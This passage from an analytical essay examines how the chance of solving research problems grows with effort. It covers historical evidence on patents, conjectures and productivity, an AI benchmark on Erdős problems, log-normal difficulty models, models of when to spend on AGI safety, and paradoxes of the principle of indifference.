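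Evenson and Kislev had some evidence for the pattern from sugarcane breeding in Barbados. The breeding station released ten important varieties selected from random crosses from 1902 to 1912, but only one from 1914 to 1928. In 1929 it began to cross plants deliberately for the traits it wanted, and this programme produced 14 commercially important varieties by 1939. The first five took 1,800 seedlings each and the next nine took 2,700 each, while the old programme needed 13,000 seedlings for each success over the same years. Returns fell within each method and recovered when breeders changed the set of plants they drew from, a change that Evenson and Kislev credit to basic research.

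The chance that the nth draw sets a record is 1/n for any continuous distribution, but the size of the improvement depends on the distribution. Returns grow faster when the distribution has a heavier tail, meaning a greater chance of exceptionally good draws. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, worked out how the best of K draws grows with K for a range of distributions, including those in the table.

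| Distribution of ideas | The best of K draws grows like | Effect of each doubling of draws, once K is large |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | √(ln K) | Adds slightly less than the last doubling |
| Exponential | ln K | Adds the same amount every time |
| Log-normal | e^√(ln K) | Raises the best by a percentage that slowly shrinks |
| Pareto | K^(1/β) | Raises the best by the same percentage every time |

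The constant β measures how thin the Pareto tail is. If β is 2, each doubling of draws makes the best idea about 41 per cent better. Improvements on the record are on average a fixed proportion of it, so they get larger as the record rises. This partly offsets the falling chance of finding one. Logarithmic returns are therefore one case among several, and nobody can observe the tail of the distribution of undiscovered ideas to tell which case applies.

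*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) uses a search model to explain why research employment in the United States rose sixfold over four decades while annual patenting and productivity growth stayed about the same. If a patent is an idea that beats the record, the 1/K rule predicts steady patenting. When total draws K grow by 5 per cent a year, the new draws in a year are 5 per cent of K, and about 1 in K of them sets a record, so records arrive at a constant rate. For productivity to keep growing exponentially as well, the distribution of ideas must have a Pareto tail.

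Jones notes that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Legal changes may explain some of the increase, so he also examined "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers had identified by comparing the texts of patents. The number of these per year rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

Jones proposes that ideas are combinations of ingredients. If researchers have tested every combination of N ingredients, they have made 2^N draws, so each new ingredient doubles the number of draws. The logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so if the quality of ideas is exponentially distributed, the best idea improves by the same amount with each new ingredient. If each ingredient takes the same effort, returns to effort are constant. The search argument gives logarithmic returns to effort only if each unit of effort produces the same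 number of draws.

### Rescher's inference

Rescher worked in the opposite direction from Cotton-Barratt, starting from the observation, made in 1978, that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science grew exponentially. The logarithm of those resources therefore grew by the same amount each year, so the total number of discoveries grew in proportion to it. Rescher explained this by the limits of scientific instruments, but Cotton-Barratt points out that this explanation can apply only in some areas.

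The inference can also be used to estimate a field's returns to effort. In Cotton-Barratt's example, spending on medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3 per cent increase in total effort then adds 0.6 months of healthy life, and each doubling adds about 14 months.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because discoveries might arrive steadily for reasons unrelated to spending. For example, a scientific community might absorb only so many new ideas a year. The two trends would then look the same even if extra money achieved nothing. To separate these explanations, someone would need to compare fields or periods in which effort grew at very different rates.

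Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, compared effort and results more directly, using the literature of nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. He measured effort by the number of people in a discipline and results by the number of first-rate contributors. He found support for Rescher's law except in the early phases of the disciplines, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Under a square-root law, a discipline with 100 times as many people has ten times as many first-rate contributors. This agrees with the fast early returns in the example of the 100 problems.

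However, Wagner-Döbler found that the ratio of results to the logarithm of manpower fluctuated a good deal over time, which he attributed to cycles in scientific progress. Cotton-Barratt also questions how closely the number of leading contributors follows a field's progress.

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, used a much larger dataset of 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million American patents. They estimated the amount of knowledge with an index of how much structure the citations between papers create. The number of publications grew exponentially, but the index grew almost linearly, both overall and in each discipline they examined. The index's growth rate sometimes changed abruptly, often around the time of a major breakthrough.

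This result may be partly built into the index, so it may support Rescher less strongly than it first appears to. Kang and colleagues calculate the index as the difference between two entropies, and the entropy of a network of N papers cannot exceed the logarithm of N. If the number of papers grows exponentially, the index cannot grow faster than linearly for long, regardless of how knowledge grows. They acknowledge that the index is new and not yet widely accepted.

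### The proof times of conjectures

Mathematics seems to offer a cleaner test, because the dates of conjectures and their proofs are usually on record. Kang and colleagues looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time from statement to proof. Since the number of mathematicians grew over that period, each mathematician seems to have achieved less. But a list of proved conjectures leaves out those that are still open.

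Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were open. The simplest model that fitted gave each conjecture a constant 1 per cent chance of being proved each year, or an average wait of 100 years. From this they estimated a 41 per cent chance that the best-known open question in computer science, whether P equals NP, would be settled by 2024. An earlier estimate, based on 18 solved problems, had been about 50 per cent. The question was still open at the end of 2024.

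A constant chance of proof per year does not necessarily imply diminishing returns, even if the number of mathematicians is growing. Hisano and Sornette also found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2 per cent a year, close to the growth of the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. The number of mathematicians per conjecture may therefore have stayed roughly constant, in which case constant returns would also produce a constant chance of proof.

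The data have other limits. Hisano and Sornette tried log-normal and two other distributions in place of a constant yearly chance of proof and found no significant difference in fit. They also thought the list probably lacked many conjectures that had taken between a few years and a few decades to prove. These easy and moderately hard problems matter most for a claim that returns are steady across orders of magnitude.

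### Drugs and productivity

Cotton-Barratt's examples come from industry as well as science. When he wrote, the number of new drugs approved in the United States had grown roughly linearly over time, even though spending had risen exponentially. He added that easy discoveries running out might not fully explain this.

The rate of new drug approvals has not stayed steady. The US Food and Drug Administration approved fewer than 30 novel drugs a year on average in the decade to 2014, and more than 40 a year in the decade after that. Unless spending growth sped up to match, returns measured in approvals have been better than logarithmic. However, about half of the later approvals were for rare diseases, so the number of drugs may have risen faster than the benefit to patients.

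Economists usually look at productivity. The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They divided the growth rate of output or technical performance by the number of researchers, adjusted for cost, to get research productivity, which fell in nearly every case they examined. By the end of the period studied, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity across the American economy halved about every 13 years.

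Later work disputes the conclusion that ideas are the bottleneck. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues followed the patents of American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between patents and growth had stayed fairly stable. They attributed the weak growth to changes in firms' output unrelated to patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, as Kortum's case shows, but total output is at least as indirect a measure of researchers' work.

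### Logarithmic in what?

The chip researchers Nicholas Bloom studied kept chip density doubling at a steady rate by increasing their effort exponentially. Their returns were logarithmic when measured in doublings of density, but each doubling of effort added far more transistors than the one before. Anyone who claims that returns are logarithmic therefore has to specify how output is measured.

In many industries, each doubling of total production cuts the cost of a product by a fixed percentage, a pattern called an experience curve. Cotton-Barratt explains this by assuming that learning effort is proportional to production and that breakthroughs multiply, so that two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. If the number of breakthroughs grows logarithmically with effort, each doubling of production then lowers the cost by a fixed percentage. When production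 also grows exponentially, as it has for semiconductors, cost falls exponentially over time, and Moore's law becomes an example of logarithmic returns.

The table gives an invented case in which each doubling of effort brings one breakthrough and each breakthrough cuts cost by 20 per cent.

| Total effort (researcher-years) | Breakthroughs | Cost of one unit | Units per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
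| 1,000 | 0 | $1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1 | $0.80 | 1.25 |
| 4,000 | 2 | $0.64 | 1.56 |
| 8,000 | 3 | $0.51 | 1.95 |
| 16,000 | 4 | $0.41 | 2.44 |

All three columns describe the same research, but the form of the returns depends on the measure. Breakthroughs rise by one with every doubling, so returns are logarithmic. The saving per unit shrinks from 20 cents to 10, so returns diminish faster than logarithmically. The gain in units per dollar grows from 0.25 to 0.49, so returns follow a power law. The measure also matters in the search models, because the logarithm of a Pareto-distributed quantity has an exponential distribution. Returns are therefore logarithmic when the best idea is measured in percentage improvements and follow a power law when it is measured by its level.

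Counts of discoveries also depend on the standard for inclusion. Rescher held that counts grow more slowly when the standard is higher, and Wagner-Döbler's data were consistent with this. When Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of leading contributors, he found constant or even increasing returns in nineteenth-century mathematics. He concluded that the law of diminishing returns was also a law of scientific mass production.

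A funder needs to measure returns in units of benefit, and choosing the unit is often a matter of judgement. Cotton-Barratt notes that quality of life seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of what a person consumes. His explanation is similar to the one he gives for research, since people buy clean drinking water before they upgrade to a mansion. If that is right, research that raises everyone's income by a constant percentage with each doubling of effort also raises welfare by a constant amount, so its returns are logarithmic in welfare. For a vaccine, the natural unit might be lives saved, and the history of productivity doesn't show how that number would grow with research effort.

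### Metered attempts on open problems

Historical studies have to estimate effort from numbers of people or total budgets, with no record of the effort that went into each failure. With AI systems, researchers can measure the effort on every problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) did this for conjectures posed or made popular by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he thought especially interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Each of five AI models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A solution counted only if it was a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

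OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Giving every problem an equal budget follows Cotton-Barratt's parallel order of work, so the share solved at each budget measures how many of the problems the model can solve for that amount.

OpenAI had not yet published the price of GPT-6 Astra, so the $300 limit was calculated from an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 therefore ran to between $545 and $572. In this run, nearly doubling the budget solved one of the 66 conjectures still open at $300. That solution cost $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the official score. One solution is not enough to fit a curve, and the budget display shown to the model also understated its spending.

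Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with the same model, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The original run cost about $20,000, at $300 per conjecture, so the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each.

Returns clearly diminished, but this was not a controlled comparison. The later attempts differed in their budgets and in how the AI agent was set up, and some conjectures had more attempts than others. Some of the money was spent solving the same conjecture again, as when the model disproved one in all six attempts. Two totals are also too few to distinguish a logarithmic curve from a power law. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a summary of the results by the research organisation Epoch AI, suggests testing more systematically how the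 number of solutions grows with the budget per attempt and the number of attempts.

The repeated attempts give some idea of how much luck matters. The six disproofs of the same conjecture cost between $47 and $271 and used three distinct arguments. The model solved two other conjectures in only one of three attempts each. So even for one model on one problem, difficulty is a range of costs rather than a fixed threshold. By contrast, the model never solved 56 other conjectures despite two to five complete attempts at each, 172 in total.

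The count has risen quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The page gives no costs for solutions from outside Epoch AI, so nobody can place them on a graph of returns to effort. Models also differ in how much they solve per dollar, as shown by the four that solved nothing for the same $300. A graph of solutions against dollars would therefore have to use a single model to separate the returns to more effort from the returns to better tools.

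## The case for a most likely difficulty: log-normal and S-shaped curves

The box model gives every order of magnitude between its limits the same probability, but few people's beliefs are that flat. Cotton-Barratt expected the true curve to have a single peak and used the box only as an approximation. In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, he noted that people can narrow the curve if they know of a rough class of similar problems or have some idea how fast work is progressing towards a solution. People with such information will usually favour one order of magnitude over the rest. He thought it might sometimes be worth drawing the whole curve, although this takes a lot of work and people are usually unsure how uncertain they are.

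### The log-normal model

The log-normal distribution is the usual choice for a curve with one peak. A difficulty D is log-normal if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. Two numbers determine the distribution: the median m, which D is as likely to exceed as to fall below, and σ, the standard deviation of ln D.

Chance of success by effort Z = Φ(ln(Z/m) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, so Φ(0) is 50 per cent and Φ(1) is about 84 per cent. If σ is 1, the difficulty has a 68 per cent chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of the median. If σ is ln 10, or about 2.3, the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, and the difficulty has the same chance of being within a factor of ten of the median.

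Difficulty will be roughly log-normal if it is the product of several independent uncertain numbers, because its logarithm is then a sum, and sums of independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Suppose a researcher guesses how many parts a problem has, how many attempts each part needs and how many researcher-years each attempt takes, and each guess has a standard deviation of a factor of three. The overall standard deviation is a factor of 6.7 rather than 27, because errors in different directions partly cancel. This argument is weaker for research problems in which one part accounts for nearly all the difficulty.

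Under a log-normal prior, the chance of success plotted against the logarithm of effort forms a symmetrical S that is steepest at the median. But a funder pays for units of effort, and the chance of success per unit peaks before the median because each order of magnitude contains ten times as many units as the one below it. The logarithm of this chance per unit is, apart from a constant, −ln D − (ln D − ln m)²/2σ², where m is the median difficulty and σ is the standard deviation of ln D. It is greatest where ln D = ln m − σ².

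Effort at which returns per unit stop rising = m × e^(−σ²)

Each unit of effort adds more than the one before up to this point, and less after it. The table shows how quickly the point moves away from the median as uncertainty grows.

| Standard deviation | Most probability in any tenfold range | Returns per unit stop rising at | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 (σ = 0.69) | 90% | 1/1.6 of the median | 24% |
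| Factor of 2.7 (σ = 1) | 75% | 1/2.7 of the median | 16% |
| Factor of 10 (σ = 2.3) | 38% | 1/200 of the median | 1.1% |
| Factor of 20 (σ = 3.0) | 30% | 1/7,900 of the median | 0.1% |

Suppose the median is 10,000 researcher-years. If σ is 1, returns rise until about 3,700 researcher-years. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, they rise only until about 50. The last row just passes Cotton-Barratt's 30 per cent test. Someone that uncertain can ignore rising returns, which matter only to people who know the difficulty to within a factor of two or three.

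The wide log-normal also gives close to logarithmic returns around its median. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the doubling centred on the median adds 12 percentage points to the chance of success. The doublings from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years and from 50,000 to 100,000 each add 8.4 points. The approximation fails further out, where the doubling from 100 to 200 adds only 2.2 points.

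### What failure does to a log-normal belief

The two models differ more after a long run of failure. The next table keeps the median at 10,000 researcher-years and the standard deviation at one order of magnitude. The last column assumes an initial 20 per cent probability that the problem is impossible.

| Failed effort (researcher-years) | Doubling chance if the problem is certainly soluble | Doubling chance with a 20% prior belief in impossibility |
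|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 24% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 39% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 4.4% |

In the middle column, the chance of success in the next doubling of effort keeps rising. Under a Pareto distribution it would stay constant, but the tail of a bell curve falls faster and faster, so after failure the remaining probability is increasingly concentrated just above the effort so far. The chance per researcher-year still falls, from 1 in 29,000 after 10,000 researcher-years to 1 in 150,000 after 100,000, because the next doubling takes ten times as many researcher-years.

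A 53 per cent chance after a million failed researcher-years is hard to believe. Someone who had expected the problem to take 10,000 would more likely conclude that the estimate was badly wrong or that no solution exists. The last column includes the possibility that no solution exists. By a million researcher-years, the chance that the problem is soluble has fallen from 80 to 8 per cent. The doubling chance peaks at about 17 per cent near 30,000 researcher-years and then declines. Allowing for the possibility that σ is much larger than the best guess has a similar but milder effect.

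A log-normal fitted Hisano and Sornette's data on conjectures about as well as a constant yearly chance of proof did, so the data do not settle which curve is right.

### Dickens's spending model

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective giving, modeled difficulty as log-normal in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. He wanted to know whether donors should spend faster if they expect the early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Many people had the intuition that they should, but he did not trust it without a calculation because people reason badly about exponential growth.

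In his model, AGI arrives at an unknown date, and everyone dies unless donors have paid for enough safety research by then. The date and the amount of research needed are both log-normally distributed. This is the threshold model with a random deadline, in which the donors succeed if Z, the effort by the deadline, reaches D. Unspent money earns a return, so waiting lets donors buy more research in total, but they may not have bought enough if AGI comes early.

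Several further assumptions make the problem solvable by computer. All donors act as one, decide on their spending once a decade and ignore everything after two centuries. They can turn any amount of money into research instantly. Before AGI they spend only on safety research, and if they survive they gain welfare equal to the logarithm of the money they have left.

Dickens took a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 from a review of surveys. With that estimate, the optimal spending rate peaks at about 3 per cent of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, donors should spend 5 per cent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent a year after that if AGI has not arrived. If the median is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 per cent a year.

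Dickens called this a toy model and claimed only that it supports the intuition that earlier AGI means faster spending. The results show the effect of changing the date of AGI, so they are not evidence that difficulty is log-normal rather than log-uniform. He also pointed out that a log-normal gives extreme values very little probability. For example, a log-normal with a 50 per cent chance of AGI within 30 years and a 95 per cent chance within 300 implies a chance above 99.9 per cent by the year 5000.

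The low spending rates depend on the assumption that donors' leftover money has value. An earlier draft gave it none, and donors spent a much larger share each decade, in some conditions everything they had. One reader objected that the draft was closer to the truth, because the value of a good future would dwarf anything donors could buy with their savings. Dickens changed the assumption because he thought donors who could spend money on only one thing would obviously spend a lot on it.

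Another reader asked about people instead of money, since good researchers seemed scarcer than funds. Dickens replied that the same program could treat recruitment as investment and research as spending. He assumed the field had 1 per cent of the workforce it needed, recruitment returned 20 per cent a year and the median date was 2050. Under those assumptions, the best plan was to only recruit until 2050, then put about 30 per cent of each decade's labour into research. He was not sure he had modelled it correctly.

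### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model of the same decision. A single funder controls all the money that donors in the effective altruism movement have set aside for AI risk, and divides each year's spending between research and influence. Research means the ability to make AGI safe given full control over it. Influence means the degree of control over how companies develop it. The model treats both as stocks that grow with spending and decay with time. With their best guesses for the constants, the equations are:

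Yearly change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

Yearly change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 × c − 0.25 × influence

The exponent 0.3 on research spending means that doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much research that year. Spreading money out therefore helps. Ignoring decay, $10 million spent evenly over ten years buys five times as much research as $10 million spent in one. Progress depends on when money is spent as well as on total effort, the single quantity in Cotton-Barratt's models. Influence halves every 2.8 years without new spending, and c, the influence that a given amount of money buys, falls as competitors enter. The estimates for c are 60 per cent of its 2015 level in 2022 and eventually 2 per cent.

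A weighted average combines the two stocks into one number, preparedness (S), in such a way that a lot of one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. The chance that AGI goes well is then a logistic function of preparedness:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. One more unit of preparedness adds roughly l × Q × (1 − Q) to the chance of success, where Q is the current chance. This gain rises from 0.09l when Q is 10 per cent to a peak of 0.25l when Q is 50 per cent. With a log-normal difficulty whose standard deviation is one order of magnitude, returns rise only until the chance of success reaches 1 per cent. The logistic curve therefore assumes much better knowledge of the scale of the problem.

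The model averages the chance of success over all possible dates of AGI, discounting later successes by 2 per cent a year to account for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. A computer then searches for the schedule with the highest average.

The table gives the optimal share of the funds to spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030, by the median date of AGI.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Steepness l | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
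|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 35% | 8% | 5% |

These figures are approximate, and Cook and Corlouer also give 6.5 per cent for the bottom right cell. They estimated that donors were spending at most 3 per cent a year. Compared with a steady 4 per cent, the optimal schedule raised the discounted chance of success by 39 per cent in relative terms in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2 per cent in the hard case with a 2050 median.

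A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, but slower spending if the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder on the early, flat part of the curve gains little from each unit spent now, and does better to invest the money until it has grown enough to fund research through the steep part. If AGI comes in eight years, there is not enough time for that growth.

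Saving was rarely optimal in the model when AGI was likely soon. One case where it was combined a 0.1 per cent chance of success at current preparedness, a 0.5 per cent discount rate and research that could largely replace influence. Slower growth of the funds lowered the optimal spending rate, but it stayed above what donors were spending. The optimal rate rose both when existing research made new research cheaper and when it made it more expensive. Only the first result was expected, and the second was left for later work.

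A second version of the model replaces money with capacity, which includes skills, people and trust. The funder can let capacity grow or use it up on direct work that soon goes out of date. If the median date for AGI was 2040 or 2050, the optimum was to use up no more than about 3 per cent of capacity a year at first. If it was 2030, the optimum was 5 to 10 per cent. The heaviest use came after the most likely date of AGI, because capacity was growing faster than the chance of AGI was falling. One reader found this strange enough to wonder whether it refuted the model.

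In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random instead of fixing them. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8 per cent before and 6 per cent after. He warned that the simulation used few samples.

### How success varies with the starting budget

Cook and Corlouer also varied the funder's starting money, with a central estimate of $4 billion, and recalculated the best schedule each time. If returns to that money were logarithmic, each tenfold increase would add the same amount to the chance of success.

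| Starting money | Discounted chance of success | Gain from the tenfold rise (points) | Gain if returns are logarithmic in starting money plus $800 million (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 3.1% | | |
| $40 million | 4.4% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| $400 million | 9.2% | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 35.1 | 35.1 |

The gains grow with every step, so returns to starting money are not logarithmic. Cook and Corlouer attribute the different schedules to the S-shaped curve, because a rich funder can move to the steep part immediately, while a poor one saves up to reach it later.

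However, Cotton-Barratt's law concerns total effort, including work already done. If a field has already had a lot of work, the total is nearly the same whether its next budget is $4 million or $40 million. The last column shows the gains from a logarithmic curve if the field had already received the equivalent of $800 million. They match the model's to within about a point. The $800 million was chosen to fit, and it is about twice the estimated $365 million that donors had already spent on research and influence. The match is weak evidence for logarithmic returns, because the curve has two adjustable numbers and there are only four gains to fit. But it shows that rising gains in a table like this one are not enough to rule out logarithmic returns.

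### Criticism and later models

The model assumes an S-shaped curve, so its results cannot show that returns to research are S-shaped. It has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The search method can also miss the best schedule. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out safety research others would do anyway. If there is a lot of that research, the funder's schedule hardly matters.

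The economist Philip Trammell reviewed the model and thought it was a good starting point, but that its mistakes made the numbers unreliable. He first questioned the assumption of a single funder. Someone who controls only part of the money must consider how other donors will respond, which turns the calculation into a game that quickly becomes too hard to solve. Cook thought the simplification worked well enough for donors who shared a goal.

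Trammell also found an error in the treatment of a "fire alarm", a late warning after which the funder spends part of the remaining money on a last push. To make late money less productive, the model gives research spending an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. But the effect of these exponents depends on the unit of money. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, $500 million produces 6.5 units of research before the alarm and 1.4 after. If it is measured in billions, the same sum produces 0.81 before and 0.97 after, so late money looks more productive.

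This error does not affect the main results, which assume no alarm, but it does affect the finding that an alarm raises the discounted chance of success by 36 to 56 per cent. The random simulation also allowed for late spending, but it avoids the mismatch because it used the same returns before and after the alarm. Cook replied that measuring money in millions avoided the reversal, and proposed keeping one exponent and multiplying late returns by a constant. In a later comment, Cook still called the implementation "subtly problematic" and had not recalculated the results.

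Another reader doubted that spending could rise so much without doing harm, since donors might already be funding every project that seemed worthwhile, or lavish spending could damage their reputation. The model assumes there is always another project only slightly worse than the last.

The inputs went out of date almost immediately. The $4 billion came from an estimate of $32.3 billion for the whole effective altruism movement, of which $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His company, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, less than a month after the model appeared. Dickens's median of 2050 is also out of date. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) gives a median seven years away.

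Dickens's newer model is about his own donations and does not include difficulty. He assumes that money will be worthless after AGI transforms the world and that he would give equal amounts each year if he knew when that would happen. If the date is equally likely to be five or ten years away, he spreads half his money over five years and half over ten, which comes to 15 per cent of the starting sum each year for the first five years and 5 per cent each year for the next five. With a continuous distribution of dates, he gives about 20 per cent in the first year, whether the distribution is log-normal or Pareto. With the Pareto distribution, he gives more at the start and his donations fall faster.

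That is four times the 5 per cent he calculated for a ten-year median. The shorter median explains some of the difference, but the assumption about leftover money probably explains more. The new model also leaves out investment returns. A commenter suggested that funds investing in AI might return 50 to 100 per cent a year, which would be a strong reason to wait. Dickens, who generally assumes 5 per cent after inflation, replied that stocks that do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

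The philosopher William MacAskill has argued for saving money for an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI, while still giving perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year now. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that donors learn from the results of earlier grants, and that going quickly from small gifts to huge ones works badly. If this is right, Dickens's first model favored waiting too much, because it assumed donors could turn any sum into research instantly.

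## The case against the prior: an arbitrary scale and arbitrary limits

The box model and the log-normal both place difficulty on a logarithmic axis, and a sceptic can accept their arithmetic but question that choice. Suppose researchers have worked on a problem up to effort z without solving it, and the largest plausible difficulty, y, is 1,000 times as high. If every order of magnitude between z and y is equally likely, the next doubling of effort has a 10 per cent chance of success. If every researcher-year between z and y is equally likely, the chance is z/(y − z), or 0.1 per cent. Two people could each spread their belief evenly because they knew no reason to do otherwise, yet reach estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

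Adding a constant to every difficulty preserves the form of a uniform prior, which gives equal amounts of effort equal probability, whereas multiplying every difficulty by a constant preserves the form of a log-uniform prior. The sceptic objects that ignorance does not tell us which of these symmetries to respect, so choosing the logarithm is a substantive assumption, as is choosing the prior's upper and lower limits.

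### The principle of indifference and its paradoxes

Laplace defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided we are equally undecided about each case. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes named this idea the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probabilities if we know no reason to prefer one to another. According to the philosopher of science John Norton in *Problems for Probability*, Keynes immediately warned that the rule could lead to contradictions.

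Keynes gives the example of a book whose cover we haven't seen. We have no more reason to think the cover is red than not red, so the probability of red is one half. The same reasoning gives one half for black and one half for blue, and the three probabilities add up to more than 1.

Norton shows that we can't always fix this problem by dividing the possibilities as finely as they will go and treating only the smallest pieces as equally likely. Colour, for example, has no smallest pieces. Visible light runs from about 400 to 700 nanometres in wavelength, and if equal ranges of wavelength are equally likely, the range from 400 to 500 is as likely as the range from 600 to 700. But physicists also measure light by frequency, and on that scale the first range is 150 terahertz wide and the second about 70. If equal ranges of frequency are equally likely, the first range is more than twice as likely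 as the second.

Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and asks how likely a cube is to have an edge of 1 centimetre or less. Spreading probability evenly over edge length gives 1/2. Spreading it evenly over face area, which goes up to 4 square centimetres, gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over volume, which goes up to 8 cubic centimetres, gives 1/8. The principle of indifference therefore gives the same event three different probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that any other power of the length gives yet another answer.

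The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a series of such paradoxes at the end of the nineteenth century. In the best known, someone draws a random chord in a circle. The probability that it is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether the person picks the chord by its angle, its distance from the centre or its midpoint. Bertrand concluded, in Norton's translation, that "the question is badly posed".

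The principle has had successes. Van Fraassen describes an eighteenth-century calculation by the naturalist Buffon, in which a needle falls on a floor marked with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If the needle's position and angle are uniformly distributed, it crosses a line with probability 1/π. Experiments have come very close to this prediction.

But physics also has cases in which nobody could have found the right division by reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three methods of counting the ways to arrange particles among states, each of which treats different arrangements as equally likely. One method is correct for photons, another for electrons, and the third for no known particle. Which arrangements are equally likely depends on the particles. On the sceptic's view, the right scale for difficulty likewise depends on facts about research, so someone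 who knows nothing about research cannot know it.

### The same paradox for research problems

The ambiguity in the cube factory example also arises in research. We can describe a problem by its difficulty, D, or by 1/D, the share of the work that one researcher-year completes. The table shows the results of spreading belief evenly over each of five measures of the same problem, with y still 1,000 times z.

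| Belief spread evenly over | Chance of success in the next doubling | Most probability in any of the three tenfold ranges |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1% | 90% |
| √D | 1.4% | 71% |
| ln D | 10% | 33% |
| 1/√D | 30% | 71% |
| 1/D | 50% | 90% |

The last row is practically the Pareto distribution with α equal to 1, so it gives the same 50 per cent as Gott's argument and Laplace's rule. The box and those versions of the Pareto distribution therefore give different answers because they spread belief over different quantities.

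A defender of the logarithm can point to the last column. Someone who spreads belief evenly over D is 90 per cent sure that the problem needs between 100 and 1,000 times the effort to date. Someone who spreads it evenly over 1/D is 90 per cent sure that it needs less than ten times. Neither can claim to be ignorant of the order of magnitude. Of the five choices, only the logarithm gives every tenfold range the same probability.

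The sceptic will answer that the column gives the probability in each tenfold range, which presupposes a logarithmic axis. With ranges of equal width in researcher-years, the uniform prior would look neutral and the log-uniform prior lopsided, with a third of its probability in the lowest 1 per cent of the range.

This answer is correct, but it only partly undermines the prior. People who think about research have a reason to count in multiples, because they know that some questions take an afternoon and others take centuries. The logarithmic scale is a reasonable choice given this knowledge, however slight, but it does not follow from knowing nothing about research problems.

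### Why an unlimited prior gives no probabilities

Even if the logarithmic scale is right, the prior needs limits. Without them its total probability is infinite instead of 1, and statisticians call such a prior improper. They often use improper priors without harm, because data can make the total finite. Suppose someone weighs a stone on a balance accurate to about a gram, starting from a prior that is flat over all weights. A reading of 500 grams makes weights far from 500 very improbable, so the total becomes finite and it hardly matters that it was infinite before.

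Failure after z units of effort rules out every difficulty below z, but it is equally consistent with a difficulty of 2z, a million times z or anything higher. Continued failure never sets a finite upper limit, so the upper limit y has to come from some other source.

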